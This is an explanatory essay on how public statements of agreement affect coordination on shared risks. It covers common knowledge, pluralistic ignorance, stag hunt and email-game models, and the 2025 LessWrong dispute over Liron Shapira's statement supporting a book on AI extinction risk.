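# Whether Public Agreement Among Like-Minded People Helps Them Coordinate on Shared Risks

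## What public agreement could change

Public agreement means openly stating a view that others around you share, for example by signing a letter, raising a hand in a meeting or replying "I think so too". Economists, psychologists and philosophers have studied whether it helps people who fear the same danger act against it together, and whether it makes them worse at judging how large the danger is. The subject comes up wherever one person acting alone achieves little, as with climate change, protest against a government or, in recent years, the risks of advanced AI.

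In a hypothetical case, ten engineers at a company that builds AI systems each privately think the next system is too dangerous to release. The company would have to delay if all ten refused to work on it, but if only one refused, it would find a replacement within a week. Because nobody has said anything and the others seem calm, each engineer concludes that no one else is worried. Then one tells the group that the release should wait, and the other nine say they agree. Each engineer now knows that the others share the worry, and that could be enough to change what they do, even though nobody has run a new test on the system.

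### What a silent group does not know

If the danger is real, it was mutual knowledge among the engineers before anyone spoke, meaning that each of them knew of it but may not have known that the others did. Common knowledge also requires that everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class whose students all know that the instructor will be late, though each may think she is the only one who knows. When one student mentions the lateness openly, her classmates learn nothing new about the instructor, but every student now knows that every other student knows. Writers on internet forums often say "mutual knowledge" when they mean common knowledge, so it helps to check which one an author means.

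No one can think an endless chain of thoughts about other people's thoughts. Ye, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground*, argue that people instead rely on a shared basis, such as a dark cloud that two friends can both see approaching, and infer from it as many levels of each other's thoughts as they need. On this view, how the engineers find out about each other matters a good deal. Ten private emails would give each of them the same information as the meeting did, but no one would know what the others had read. Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Prosocial Media*, claim more generally that events many people watch at once coordinate them much more powerfully than events they observe privately.

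The engineers also misjudged one another, and in the same direction. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, which occurs when most members of a group misjudge what most other members privately think. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), a review of the research, describes a survey of American college students that Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport published in 1931. Most White fraternity members said they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, but they believed they were in the minority, and most members consistently voted to keep racial minorities out.

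Silence can produce this error by itself. A student who is lost in a lecture keeps quiet for fear of asking something stupid, then takes the other students' silence as a sign that they understand. The same review describes bystanders at an emergency who are each alarmed but see the others doing nothing and decide that no action is needed. A bystander alone would probably have assumed that anyone else would be alarmed too, so the error in these cases comes from seeing how other people behave.

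Some people go further than keeping quiet and, under social pressure, state in public a view they do not hold in private. This is called preference falsification, a term from Timur Kuran, whose definition is quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*. *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance* (Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand, 2026) distinguishes it from silence. College students who profess a love of heavy drinking to fit in are falsifying a preference. Republicans who favour childhood vaccines but drop out of online discussions to avoid a fight are only staying silent. An engineer who tells the manager that the release looks fine despite private doubts is also falsifying a preference, and has probably misled colleagues more than one who said nothing.

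### Two games with different answers

If the engineers learn that they agree, whether any of them should act differently depends on what each stands to gain or lose.

In a coordination problem, each person wants to act if enough others act, and otherwise prefers not to. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, borrows David Hume's example of two men in a boat, each with an oar, who get nowhere unless both row. The usual model is the stag hunt, named after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a deer together or a hare alone. Skyrms sets the payoffs at 4 for hunting the deer with a partner, 0 for hunting it alone, and 3 for hunting a hare, whatever the partner does. Here, the hunters are two of the engineers, Ana and Ben, and "act" means refusing to work on the release. Ana's payoff comes first in each cell.

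| | Ben acts | Ben stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana acts** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Ana stays out** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Whether both act or both stay out, neither gains by switching alone, so the pair can get stuck staying out with 3 each even though both would prefer the 4 they would get by acting together. Let *p* be Ana's estimate of the probability that Ben will act. Acting gives her 4*p* on average and staying out gives her 3, so she should act if 4*p* > 3, or *p* > 3/4, and believing that Ben is as likely to act as not isn't enough.

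Hearing from Ben can help. Say Ana gives him a one in five chance of sharing her worry, and thinks he would act nine times in ten if he did and never if he didn't. Then *p*, her estimate of the chance that he acts, is 0.18, and she stays out. When Ben tells her he is worried, *p* rises to 0.9 and she acts. But if she thinks a worried Ben would act only six times in ten, *p* rises only to 0.6 when he tells her, and she still stays out. Ben can share her worry without being ready to act on it. His readiness also depends on what he expects of Ana, so it matters that each knows the other has heard.

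Coordination is harder in larger groups. If the refusal works only when all ten engineers join, and Ana treats the other nine as independent, she needs to be about 97% sure of each of them before acting is worth the risk. Hume thought that two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow but a thousand could not. Most real efforts don't need everybody, though, and people differ in how many others must act before they will join. This number is a person's participation threshold. An engineer with a threshold of five signs a protest letter once five colleagues have signed it.

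An assurance contract is a pledge that takes effect only if enough other people make it too, such as a letter whose organiser publishes the names only after 100 people have signed. It raises the 0 in the table to roughly 3, because if Ana signs and too few others do, she ends up about where she would have been by staying out.

None of this carries over to a free-rider problem, in which each person gains by leaving the effort to others, whatever the others do. A household that skips the street's clean-up day gets a clean street if the neighbours turn up, and saves its Saturday if they don't. The two-person version is the prisoner's dilemma. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, present it as a choice between high and low effort in a joint enterprise:

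| | Ben: high effort | Ben: low effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana: high effort** | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| **Ana: low effort** | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

If Ben works hard, Ana gets 7 by working hard and 8 by slacking. If Ben slacks, she gets 5 by working hard and 6 by slacking. Slacking is therefore worth exactly 1 more to her at every value of *p*, even if she knows that Ben agrees with her or is certain that he will do his share. Both slack and get 6, though they would each have preferred the 7 they could have had if both had worked hard.

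Real people depart from this theory, which assumes purely selfish players who meet once. In *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, Duffy and Feltovich (2000) had students play prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt games for small cash prizes, ten rounds each with a new partner every round. In some sessions, one member of each pair could first send a non-binding message about their intended choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the theory predicts no cooperation, players cooperated 22% of the time without messages and 40% with them. In the stag hunt, the share of pairs whose choices matched rose from 51% without messages to 84% with them. A possible reason, which Farrell and Rabin mention, is that at moderate stakes people behave as if they want to cooperate with anyone who cooperates with them, which turns a prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt.

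Repetition can have the same effect on players who care only about themselves. Skyrms works through a prisoner's dilemma in which there is always a 60% chance of another round. A player who cooperates until betrayed and then always defects earns 7.5 on average against a partner who does the same, while a constant defector earns 7 against that partner. Against a constant defector, the first strategy earns 4 and constant defection earns 5. By the earlier calculation, cooperating gives the higher average if the partner seems more than two-thirds likely to return it. So colleagues who expect to work together for years may be in a stag hunt even when a single week of their work looks like a prisoner's dilemma, and an outsider will often find it hard to tell which game they are playing.

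### What "I think so too" does

People who publicly agree can show others what they believe, give evidence that the belief is true, and commit themselves to act. One statement may do all three, but each effect can fail in a different way.

Telling people what others believe changed *p* in Ana's case. This works only if the people who speak resemble the people who don't. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* describes a 1972 study of Vassar College, which then had a liberal ethos. Students there overestimated how liberal their fellow students were, which the study's author attributed to a vocal minority of the most liberal students and faculty. Public statements had produced the misperception at Vassar, whereas silence had produced it in the fraternities.

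Public agreement also works only if speakers mean what they say. Normative conformity is following others to be accepted or to avoid punishment, as when a juror votes with the other eleven to avoid keeping everyone late. If some of the nine engineers said "I think so too" just to go along with the group, Ana has fewer allies than she counted.

People also follow others because their choices seem to be evidence about what is true, as when a traveller in an unfamiliar station follows the crowd to find the exit. This is called informational conformity. The distinction between it and normative conformity goes back to Deutsch and Gerard's 1955 experimental paper, *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, which also notes that the two influences commonly occur together. Following others for information is often sensible, but more so when they made up their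 own minds. Suppose each engineer's private reading of the test results is right two times in three, and the odds of real danger start out even. If ten engineers say the system is dangerous, the meeting sounds the same whether or not they reached that conclusion independently, but the odds of danger are 1,024 to 1 if they did and only 2 to 1 if nine of them took the first one's word for it.

People can copy others in this way without being foolish or timid. In an information cascade, people rationally ignore their own evidence and copy those before them. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) cites patients who turned down good kidneys for transplant because earlier patients in the queue had turned them down.

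Commitment is the hardest of these effects to get from words alone. Economists call a message cheap talk when sending it does not itself change the sender's payoff and binds no one. Such a message can still be believable. A friend who says which restaurant she is heading for, for example, wants company and gains nothing by misleading anyone. The stag hunt is less clear. With the payoffs above, Ana gets 3 from staying out whatever Ben does, so if she plans to stay out, she has no reason to lie to him. Farrell and Rabin discuss a version in which a hunter who goes after rabbits gets 8 if the other hunts stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. She then wants her partner to hunt stag whatever she plans to do herself, so she has a reason to promise to hunt stag even if she won't. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that such a promise is worthless in that game. Farrell and Rabin take the argument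 seriously but suspect that talk would still help a good deal. In practice, people who benefit when others take risks have a similar motive to exaggerate their own resolve.

A costly signal, the opposite of cheap talk, shows commitment because an uncommitted person would not accept the loss it involves. The chapter *Cheap Talk* in the book *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* mentions an antelope's conspicuous vertical leap, which may reliably show that the animal is fast enough to escape. For an engineer, resigning over the release is a costly signal, clicking "like" under a colleague's post is not, and signing a public letter falls somewhere between, depending on how the employer reacts. Commitment can also help in cases where information can't. If Ana would lose more than 1 by breaking a public promise, in respect or anything else she values, then slacking is no longer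 her better choice in the second table, though it was before at every value of *p*.

### Action and accuracy

Visible agreement could make joint action more likely and also make the group's beliefs less accurate, so each effect needs separate evidence.

The effects can also reinforce each other. If the engineers convince one another that the danger is worse than it is, they will place more value on stopping the release. If the 4 in the stag hunt table rises to 6, for example, Ana needs *p* to be above only 1/2 instead of 3/4. A group can thus coordinate better because it judges the danger less accurately, so a successful joint refusal would not show that the engineers had read the test results correctly.

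Speaking up might make people's beliefs about each other more accurate but their beliefs about the danger less so. The silent engineers were badly wrong about their colleagues, but they had formed ten separate opinions about the system. After the meeting they know where everyone stands, and any further opinions they form will be less independent. Giving reasons along with verdicts may limit this loss. In the basic model that Bikhchandani and colleagues review, people who can see their predecessors' private evidence eventually settle on the right choice, while people who see only the choices often settle on the wrong one.

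The question about action is easier to study than the one about accuracy, since researchers can count who signs, shows up or pays. To measure accuracy, they need a question with a known answer. Deutsch and Gerard asked their subjects to match the lengths of lines, which anyone could check with a ruler. Nobody can check the danger in the engineers' case so directly, so most of what researchers can learn about accuracy has to come from much simpler tasks.

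## The dispute among rationalists over voicing agreement

The rationalists are a loose, mostly online community that grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings on how to reason well. Many of them think advanced AI could kill everyone, and since 2009 they have argued about whether people who share that worry say so too rarely. Both sides have relied on experience and reasoning and have measured very little.

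### A synagogue and a mailing list

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate*, compares two fundraising appeals. At the synagogue he had to attend when he was younger, the rabbi and the treasurer explained the year's expenses, and members then called out their pledges from their seats. Years later, he sent his own appeal, for the nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to several mailing lists read largely by programmers, science fiction fans and other technology enthusiasts.

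Readers almost immediately began posting their reasons for not donating. Some questioned the organisation's mission, and others suggested where else it could get money, though none offered to approach those funders. Meanwhile, donations were arriving through PayPal, some with notes of encouragement, but no donor posted to the lists. Yudkowsky writes that each donor was alone as far as they knew, and that when they looked at the list the next day, they found arguments for why they shouldn't have donated.

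Yudkowsky blames a culture of objections. He imagines a conference where the first person at the microphone agrees with the whole talk and calls the speaker brilliant, and the second says slide 14 was beautiful. He thinks his readers would flee the room, though they would find a queue of people criticizing the slides normal. His main criticism is that a group which tolerates only disagreement hears only some of its members' honest thoughts, and so is as one-sided as a group that forbids disagreement. On the mailing lists, supporters kept quiet and opposition looked unanimous, just as agreement looks unanimous in a cult where doubters keep quiet.

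He also blames embarrassment about strong feelings, which makes people reluctant to say how much they care about a cause. He doesn't want rationalists to copy cults. If he were training people to reason, he would teach them to agree as well as disagree, and have everyone dress differently one day and wear a uniform on another. His practical model is the synagogue, where people announced their pledges, which encouraged others to do the same. Nobody went along the rows asking each person how much they would give. Those with nothing to give stayed silent, and those with objections raised them at some other time. For readers who don't like that arrangement, he makes a weaker proposal that supporters and critics both speak in public.

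A newcomer would hear both sides under the weaker proposal, but under the synagogue's custom, a newcomer who comes only to the appeal hears pledges and no objections, the reverse of the mailing list's problem. This probably does little harm in a congregation that can discuss objections at its weekly meetings, but a mailing list may have no other occasion to discuss them.

### How far two anecdotes go

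Yudkowsky ran the fundraiser himself, so unlike anyone else on the lists, he could see the private donations as well as the public posts. His story is therefore decent evidence that silent support and loud objection can coexist in one group. But he gives no figures for how many people donated or objected, and a single case can't establish how often this happens.

The story is much weaker evidence that the silence cost MIRI money, because the two appeals differed in so many ways. Members of a congregation sit in the same room, often know each other and are paying for something they use. The mailing lists' readers were scattered across the internet, and Yudkowsky was asking them to fund an unusual cause. Any of these differences could explain why one appeal went more smoothly. He also describes the synagogue from memory and chose it because its appeal worked. In the same essay he warns against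 imitating the Raëlians, a flying-saucer religion with tens of thousands of followers, because there may be a hundred failed saucer cults for every famous one. A successful synagogue appeal may be unrepresentative for the same reason.

The donors in the story had also already given, despite the silence. If the silence did harm, the harm was lost donations from readers who would have donated if they had seen others do so, or from donors who would have given again. Yudkowsky couldn't see how many such people there were, and it isn't obvious that public support would have moved them. Giving to a charity is at least partly a free-rider problem, so learning that others have paid can be a reason to keep one's money. Yudkowsky explains the synagogue's success in terms of willpower. He says people often have trouble getting as motivated as they would like to be, and social encouragement helps. If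 he is right, public pledges could raise money even where free-riding is tempting, but two anecdotes are not enough to show that he is.

### The statement of September 2025

The argument resumed when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence, an AI capable enough to defeat humanity, using anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. The book became a New York Times bestseller. Members of LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded and that a newer team now runs, debated the book and often criticised it. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, thought this discussion misrepresented what members believed, and responded with a post, *Statement of Support for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (Shapira, 2025).

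Shapira said he wanted to build "mutual knowledge", by which he meant common knowledge, that many, perhaps most, members supported the book. He was thinking of newer members, who might not have seen the long record of support for these ideas on the site, and of outsiders, who might check LessWrong to find out how seriously to take the book. He argued that neither group would learn much from the front page, because members vote for the kind of content they want to see more of, which is active discussion, including criticism and nitpicks.

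The statement opened with "I support *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*" and then made three claims. In the original version, the first was that the book's thesis was basically right, which Shapira summarised as a chance of 15% or more that superintelligent AI built in the next decade or two would soon kill everyone. One commenter called this summary absurd because the book's claim is far stronger, and asked why he had picked 15% rather than 80% or 95%. The same commenter put the chance of an AI takeover at about 45%, and the chance of human extinction after a takeover at about 30%. Together these give a chance of roughly 14%, so the commenter rejected the book's confidence but nearly met Shapira's 15% threshold for supporting it.

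Shapira then switched to a close paraphrase of the book's thesis, that such an AI "will cause human extinction", and called this "likely, or at least all-too-plausibly right". This stated the thesis accurately but made it harder to tell who agreed with it. Another commenter complained that whether they agreed depended on what probability "all-too-plausibly" implied. Shapira answered that anyone unsure could leave themselves out, or flip a coin, because he wanted to reach the people for whom it wasn't a close call. He thought they were already a large share of the membership. But a total wouldn't show how many people were at 30% and how many were at 95%.

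The statement was harder to endorse as a whole because it also claimed that the world would be much better off if the book became a huge bestseller, and that MIRI's work deserved more attention and respect than it got. The commenter at 14% thought the bestseller claim was probably right, and considered MIRI's arguments about AI risk underrated but its technical work overrated. Another had preordered the book and bought two extra copies as gifts, but wanted people to judge the arguments on their merits and said this was about the issue, not about supporting MIRI or any particular book. A third thought the title was more true than not, but had skimmed the book and found it underwhelming. A count of signatures could therefore have understated agreement with the thesis as easily as overstated it.

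Shapira's model was the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, a single sentence signed by prominent researchers and executives that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. He wrote that many people had thought the sentence too obvious to need saying, while others had assumed that experts did not agree on it. He still brought it up whenever someone online dismissed the risk as unserious. A commenter pointed out that signing a 22-word statement is different from supporting a 256-page book.

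### Objections and replies

Most of the case against the statement came from one commenter, who debated Shapira at length. The critic objected, among other things, to the word "support", arguing that a book doesn't need help, so it was unclear what a supporter was claiming or promising to do. The critic cited *Ethnic Tension and Meaningless Arguments*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, which points out that people readily say whether they are "pro-Israel" or "pro-Palestine" though neither label commits them to any particular fact, moral principle or policy. Shapira replied that the short sentence only stood for the longer claims underneath, which were clear. When the critic said that "agree with" would at least mean something, Shapira accepted that "Statement of ~agreement" would probably have been a better title. The critic later granted that "support" does have a meaning within a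 political contest.

The critic did not want LessWrong to host such contests. They accepted that a statement of support could be a sensible political move, and they did not object to common knowledge or coordination. But they worried that once a forum becomes a place for rallying people, members start treating arguments as weapons and stop paying attention to nuance. They said they would use the site less if this became common, and called it a step towards destroying a very special place, though possibly a step worth taking. *IABIED Misc. Discussion Thread*, a post from later that month, quotes a similar view from another member, Steven Byrnes. He was happy for people to campaign on social media, in op-eds and nearly everywhere else, as long as they kept LessWrong for nitpicky discussion: "Just one website of carve-out. I don't think this is asking too much!"

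Shapira called this the strongest part of the case against him and said that LessWrong could be whatever its members wanted. But he thought it sad that nobody had created a place where the community could show what it agreed on. He also disputed the contrast between thinking and politics. He thought that collecting what people already believe, so that everyone can see it, was part of good thinking, and that he could do it without anyone's name.

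The critic's most serious objection was that the new statement could make members' beliefs less accurate. They argued that the 2023 statement worked because the public had good reason to defer to the experts who signed it, whereas only LessWrong members care what other members think. If the new statement persuaded anyone, it would therefore persuade members, who would add their own names and make the list more persuasive still. The critic thought this was exactly how groupthink arises. They didn't predict a runaway process, but they said that groupthink comes in degrees, and that if the statement was unlikely to persuade members in this way, it was unlikely to work at all.

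The more each signature persuades others to sign, the less the length of the list reflects independent opinion. Suppose, as a rough model, that 100 members would sign on their own judgement and each signature persuades *r* further members on average. As long as *r* is below 1 and there are plenty of members left to persuade, the total comes to 100/(1 − *r*). With *r* at 0.1, the list has about 111 names, and readers who take it as 111 independent opinions are only slightly wrong. With *r* at 0.5, it has 200, half of them from people who were following the others.

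The critic's argument does not account for the possibility that members who already accept the thesis sign only after seeing that others have. In that case, the list grows without anyone changing their mind about AI, and it becomes a better guide to what members think. To distinguish this from members persuading one another, an observer would have to ask members for their views before showing them the list.

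In reply, Shapira denied that only members care what members think, because he took LessWrong's goal to be leading the world towards correct opinions on important topics. The critic answered that this goal doesn't appear in the site's own description of its purpose, and that having it wouldn't mean outsiders were listening. Shapira appealed to the community's motto that rationalists should win, which he took to mean that they should care about their effect on the world. He conceded that his case would be about half as strong if outsiders weren't listening. The rest of his case was the benefit to members themselves, which he never explained in much detail. The critic complained that Shapira kept restating that mutual knowledge was good as if that were an argument.

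The two came closest when Shapira asked for the smallest change that would make the post acceptable. The critic suggested a post that expressed curiosity about how far members agreed, quoted specific claims from the book, and let readers add their own claims and mark each one with agreement, disagreement or, preferably, a probability. The critic would have voted strongly for such a post. Shapira thanked them and said the results would be a stronger signal of agreement than his own statement, if the agreement was really there. After another member told him that the site's reaction buttons could serve as a poll, he added one to the thread. He limited it to the book's thesis and dropped the other two claims, though it still opened with "I support". One member clicked "agree" on the poll but refused to vote for the post, because they didn't want the front page to become a place for signalling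 positions. Shapira still wanted the front page to look supportive when something this important happened.

Polling people on exact claims fixes several faults in the statement. It would separate someone at 14% from someone at 95%, and admirers of MIRI from people who only accept its conclusion. It also makes disagreement visible, as Yudkowsky's weaker proposal requires. But later voters may still follow earlier ones if they can see the running totals, so it would be safer to hide the results until voting ends. A poll, like a statement, also counts only the people who choose to take part. Even a perfect poll wouldn't show how many of those who agree are ready to act.

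### The "circular firing squad"

Shapira and Holly Elmore, the executive director of the protest group PauseAI US, made a broader accusation. At a launch-day livestream on 16 September, later released as Doom Debates' *These Effective Altruists Betrayed Me* (2025), Elmore discussed what the episode's notes call the "circular firing squad" problem of AI safety, in which people on the same side attack each other. The phrase became the title of a much longer Doom Debates conversation later that month, *Are We A Circular Firing Squad?* (2025), whose notes complain that Yudkowsky could get onto the bestseller list but not to the top of LessWrong. They also say that because rationalists refuse to turn their shared beliefs into signals and actions, members who see a high risk of catastrophe join AI companies rather than movements to pause AI.

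Part of the accusation depends on how well a front page full of criticism reflects members' opinions. Suppose that 800 of a forum's 1,000 members support a book and 200 don't. Supporters have little to add to the book's arguments, so only one in a hundred of them writes a post, while one in ten critics does. That produces 8 favourable posts and 20 critical ones, so about 71% of the posts are critical although only 20% of the members are. If both groups were equally likely to post, the same front page would mean that about 71% of members were critics. Readers therefore can't estimate the share of critics from the posts unless they know how likely each group is to post.

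LessWrong's posting rates were probably uneven in this way. In the 2026 episode *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Shapira recalled the site's team telling him that the book was great and members were very interested in it, but that the site existed to bring out new information and another good book from Yudkowsky wasn't much of a surprise. Some of the criticism also came from supporters, and a count of critical remarks would have counted them as opponents. In the *IABIED Misc. Discussion Thread*, a reader who was already convinced of the danger, and who had preordered the book and promoted it on social media, wrote a long paragraph on the flaws in its fictional takeover story.

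Members wrote in the book's favour too. *The title is reasonable*, a long defence of the book on the same forum, argues that many complaints about the title don't contradict the book's thesis. *No, Seriously, If Anyone Builds It, [Probably] Everyone Dies* gathers other people's reactions and promises a very positive review. The site also gave its homepage a theme based on the book, though Neyman expressed mixed feelings about the theme in *Eric Neyman's Shortform*. However, the *IABIED Misc. Discussion Thread* says that nobody had started a general discussion of the book in the ten days after publication, which fits the complaint that members were rather unenthusiastic about it.

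Shapira and Elmore explain that coolness differently. In the statement, Shapira assumes that support was widespread but hard to see, while Elmore thinks enthusiasm was missing. When she pressed people, they would admit with a shrug that it was good for Yudkowsky to get the word out, and she concluded that they cared more about technical discussion than about saving the world. The shrug is weak evidence for that, since people who had agreed with Yudkowsky for years and saw nothing new to discuss would likely shrug too.

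Members also probably felt less isolated than Yudkowsky's donors may have. LessWrong's introduction calls AI one of the most important topics for humanity, possibly the most important, so a member who worried about AI could hardly have felt alone. Members could still have misjudged how many others accepted the book's much stronger claim.

Visible agreement about the danger might not change the minds of members who join AI companies. *The title is reasonable* lists several reasons why people who take the danger seriously might oppose shutting down AI development, such as the possibility that AI systems could help make their successors safe. Someone who thinks this could see every other member's estimate of the risk and still join. A poll would have to ask about remedies as well as dangers to show whether the community agreed on what to do.

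According to the notes to the September episode, it was also unrealistic to expect any other community to rally strongly behind Yudkowsky's message while LessWrong stayed out of the fray. Nine months later, Shapira granted that the book had done well in the mainstream and that members of Congress, including Senator Bernie Sanders, had taken up the issue. Elmore said she heard every day of people who came to PauseAI because they had read the book. LessWrong's endorsement was evidently not necessary for this much success, though it might have added to it. Shapira still regretted that MIRI had no community around it to give the book social support.

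### Claims that someone could check

No measurement can settle what LessWrong is for. But much of the dispute turns on facts:

- Shapira believes that many or most members accept the book's thesis and that newer members don't realise it. Someone could test this by asking members what they think themselves and also what they expect other members to think. If the guesses turned out to be accurate, a public statement would have little to correct.
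- Yudkowsky believes that people who already agree with a cause will do more for it when they see others pledge. The critic never denied this, and even accepted that a statement of support made political sense.
- The critic expects a visible count to change what members believe about AI, while Shapira expects it mainly to reveal what they believe already.
- They disagree about whether anyone outside LessWrong pays attention to what its members think.
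- Byrnes assumes that people can nitpick on one website and campaign everywhere else. The reader who did both is one example in his favour. If most critics never get round to the campaigning, Shapira's complaint is stronger.
- The critic fears that rallying would drive away people who come to LessWrong to think. They said that they would use it less themselves, but nobody knows how many others would.

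## Models in which a public statement makes joint action possible

Yudkowsky attributed the power of public pledges to social encouragement. Game theorists have another explanation, which would hold even for people with perfect willpower and no wish to fit in. In a coordination problem, each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do, and one public statement can sometimes settle those expectations when a long exchange of private messages can't. This explanation relies on mathematical models of ideal reasoners, so it doesn't show that real people behave this way.

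### The email game

The standard example comes from Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989). It is closely related to a puzzle about two generals on separate hills, who must attack together but can communicate only by messengers who may get lost.

In a version with the engineers, Ana runs a safety test that Ben can't see and that has an 80% chance of finding a danger. If it finds one, the payoffs match the earlier stag hunt table. Each engineer gets 4 if both refuse to work, anyone who stays out gets 3, and anyone who refuses alone gets 0. If it doesn't, anyone who refuses gets 0 and anyone who stays out gets 3. When the test finds a danger, Ana's computer automatically emails Ben. His computer confirms receipt, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until an email gets lost, which happens to 1% of them. Ana and Ben can each see how many emails their own computer has sent.

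When there is a danger, an average of 99 emails get through. Ana and Ben then both know about the danger, know that the other knows, and so on for dozens of levels. Yet neither will ever act. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, set out the reasoning, which runs as follows with these numbers:

1. Suppose Ben has received nothing. Either the test found no danger, which had a 20% chance, or it found one and the first email got lost, which had a 0.8% chance. He is about 96% sure that there is no danger, so he stays out.
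2. Suppose Ana knows of the danger but has received no confirmation. Either her email got lost, or it arrived and Ben's reply got lost. The first is slightly more likely, at 50.25%, because the second requires one email to arrive before another goes missing. If her email got lost, Ben stays out, by step 1. She can therefore be at most 49.75% sure that he will act. She needs to be more than 75% sure, so she stays out.
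3. Suppose Ben has received Ana's email and replied, but has heard nothing since. By the same calculation, there is a 50.25% chance that his reply got lost, and in that case Ana stays out, by step 2. So he stays out too.

The same argument applies after 50 emails or 500. Whoever sent the last one thinks it is slightly more likely to have been lost than to have arrived. More reliable email doesn't help. If each email has a probability *ε* of getting lost, the chance that the last one was lost is 1/(2 − *ε*), which is above one half however small *ε* is.

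If Ana instead announced the result in front of Ben, acting together would be an equilibrium, meaning neither could gain by switching alone. Staying out together would still be an equilibrium, so the announcement would make joint action possible but not guarantee it.

Private or unreliable messages alone don't cause the failure. Morris and Shin consider a case in which the first person sends one message and the second never replies. Suppose Ben will act whenever he gets Ana's email. Ana can then be 99% sure that he will act, so she acts, and Ben knows from her email that she will. With these payoffs, the plan works as long as fewer than a quarter of emails get lost. Morris and Shin say the generals would be "exceptionally foolish" to rely on endless confirmations.

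People often can't choose how news reaches them, though. *Faulty Communication: Some Variations on the Electronic Mail Game* extends Rubinstein's result to groups of more than two that meet publicly but never with all members present. Engineers who talk only in overlapping lunch groups might have this problem. *Coordination in an Email Game without "Almost Common Knowledge"* (2003) adds a mediator who informs both players in the same way, and finds that they can act together if messages are reliable enough.

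Timing can cause a similar failure. Morris and Shin describe generals whose messages always arrive, with an equal chance of arriving instantly or after a short delay. The generals have no synchronised clocks, and each loses more from a second of attacking alone than he gains from a second of attacking together. Each therefore waits until he is sure that the other has started, so neither ever attacks. Two engineers who each want to be the second to resign could also wait for ever, but they could avoid this by agreeing to resign at noon on Friday.

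The outcome of the email game also depends on who bears the loss when an attempt fails. In the stag hunt, someone who acts alone bears all of it. Morris and Shin show that if both people suffer equally whenever only one acts, each needs less confidence that the other will act. With the payoffs here, the required confidence falls from 75% to about 43%, so Ana would act even without a confirmation. A promise to share the lost pay of anyone the company dismisses would move the engineers closer to this case.

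### How much shared confidence is enough

Joint action can't require full common knowledge, since a single email with a 1% chance of getting lost is enough to make it possible. The game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a weaker condition, common *p*-belief, in 1989. *Common p-Belief* (Kajii and Morris, 1997) defines a fact as common *p*-belief when each person gives it a probability of at least *p*, each is at least *p* sure that all the others do too, and so on.

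This chain is as endless as the one for common knowledge, but Monderer and Samet showed that all of it holds whenever an event occurs that meets two conditions. First, whenever the event happens, everyone is at least *p* sure that it has happened. Second, the event makes everyone at least *p* sure of the fact in question.

With a single email, the event is that Ana's message arrived. Ben is then certain of it and Ana is 99% sure, so they have common 0.99-belief in the danger. With endless confirmations, no such event exists for any *p* of one half or more, so Ana and Ben can have dozens of levels of knowledge about each other's knowledge and still not have common ½-belief.

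In the stag hunt, the engineers can act together if the danger is common ¾-belief. If each engineer acts exactly when this condition holds, each can be at least 75% sure that the other will act, so neither has a reason to do otherwise. More generally, if each person gains 1 when both act and loses *M* when acting alone, the required level is *M*/(*M* + 1), where *M* is 3 in the table. If acting alone meant dismissal and a loss of 19, the engineers would need common 0.95-belief, and a meeting where people might be looking at their phones may no longer be public enough.

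Morris and Shin add a limit that applies when people can choose from a continuous range of actions. Suppose that the two generals, now at peace, want to meet somewhere on a long street, preferably at the open-air bar at one end if it is dry and at the restaurant at the other end if it is wet. One sees the weather, and the other has a forecast that is right 99% of the time. On a dry day, the first general moves slightly away from the bar in case his friend has the wrong forecast. His friend allows for this and moves too, and the adjustments add up until their only stable arrangement is to meet at the same spot whatever the weather. This happens unless the forecast is perfect. If they could choose only the bar or the restaurant, a good forecast would be enough. For similar reasons, engineers would probably find it easier to coordinate on whether to refuse than on exactly how long a delay to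 demand.

### Rituals and networks

In *Rational Ritual*, Chwe (2001) uses common knowledge to explain why societies hold ceremonies, rallies and other events with large audiences. Everyone in the audience receives the message and sees that the others have received it. He thinks some meeting places, such as the kivas of the prehistoric American Southwest, are round because people who face inward can check that everyone else is paying attention. On a smaller scale, ten people copied openly on an email can each see who else received it, unlike with a blind copy.

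Chwe's clearest political example is the price of bread in Egypt. When President Anwar el-Sadat tried to raise it in 1977, after many years without a change, there were major riots. The government then gradually made the loaves smaller and quietly replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. Buyers could notice that their own loaves had changed, but couldn't tell how many others had noticed. This fits Chwe's theory, although it is hard to know how much of the calm was due to people not noticing at all.

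Chwe also looks at advertising, including the 1984 Super Bowl commercial that introduced Apple's Macintosh. The computer was incompatible with others, so it was worth more to each buyer if many people bought one, and viewers of the commercial knew that millions of others were watching. Chwe finds that popular programmes can charge advertisers more per viewer, and that companies selling such products tend to pay the higher price. This pattern is better evidence than the Macintosh example alone, but advertisers may have other reasons to value a large audience.

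Public events can also strengthen the authority that people want to resist. In Chwe's account, obeying a ruler is often a coordination problem too, because people are more willing to obey when they expect everyone else to. A company meeting where staff applaud the coming release could discourage Ana as much as a meeting of worried engineers could encourage her.

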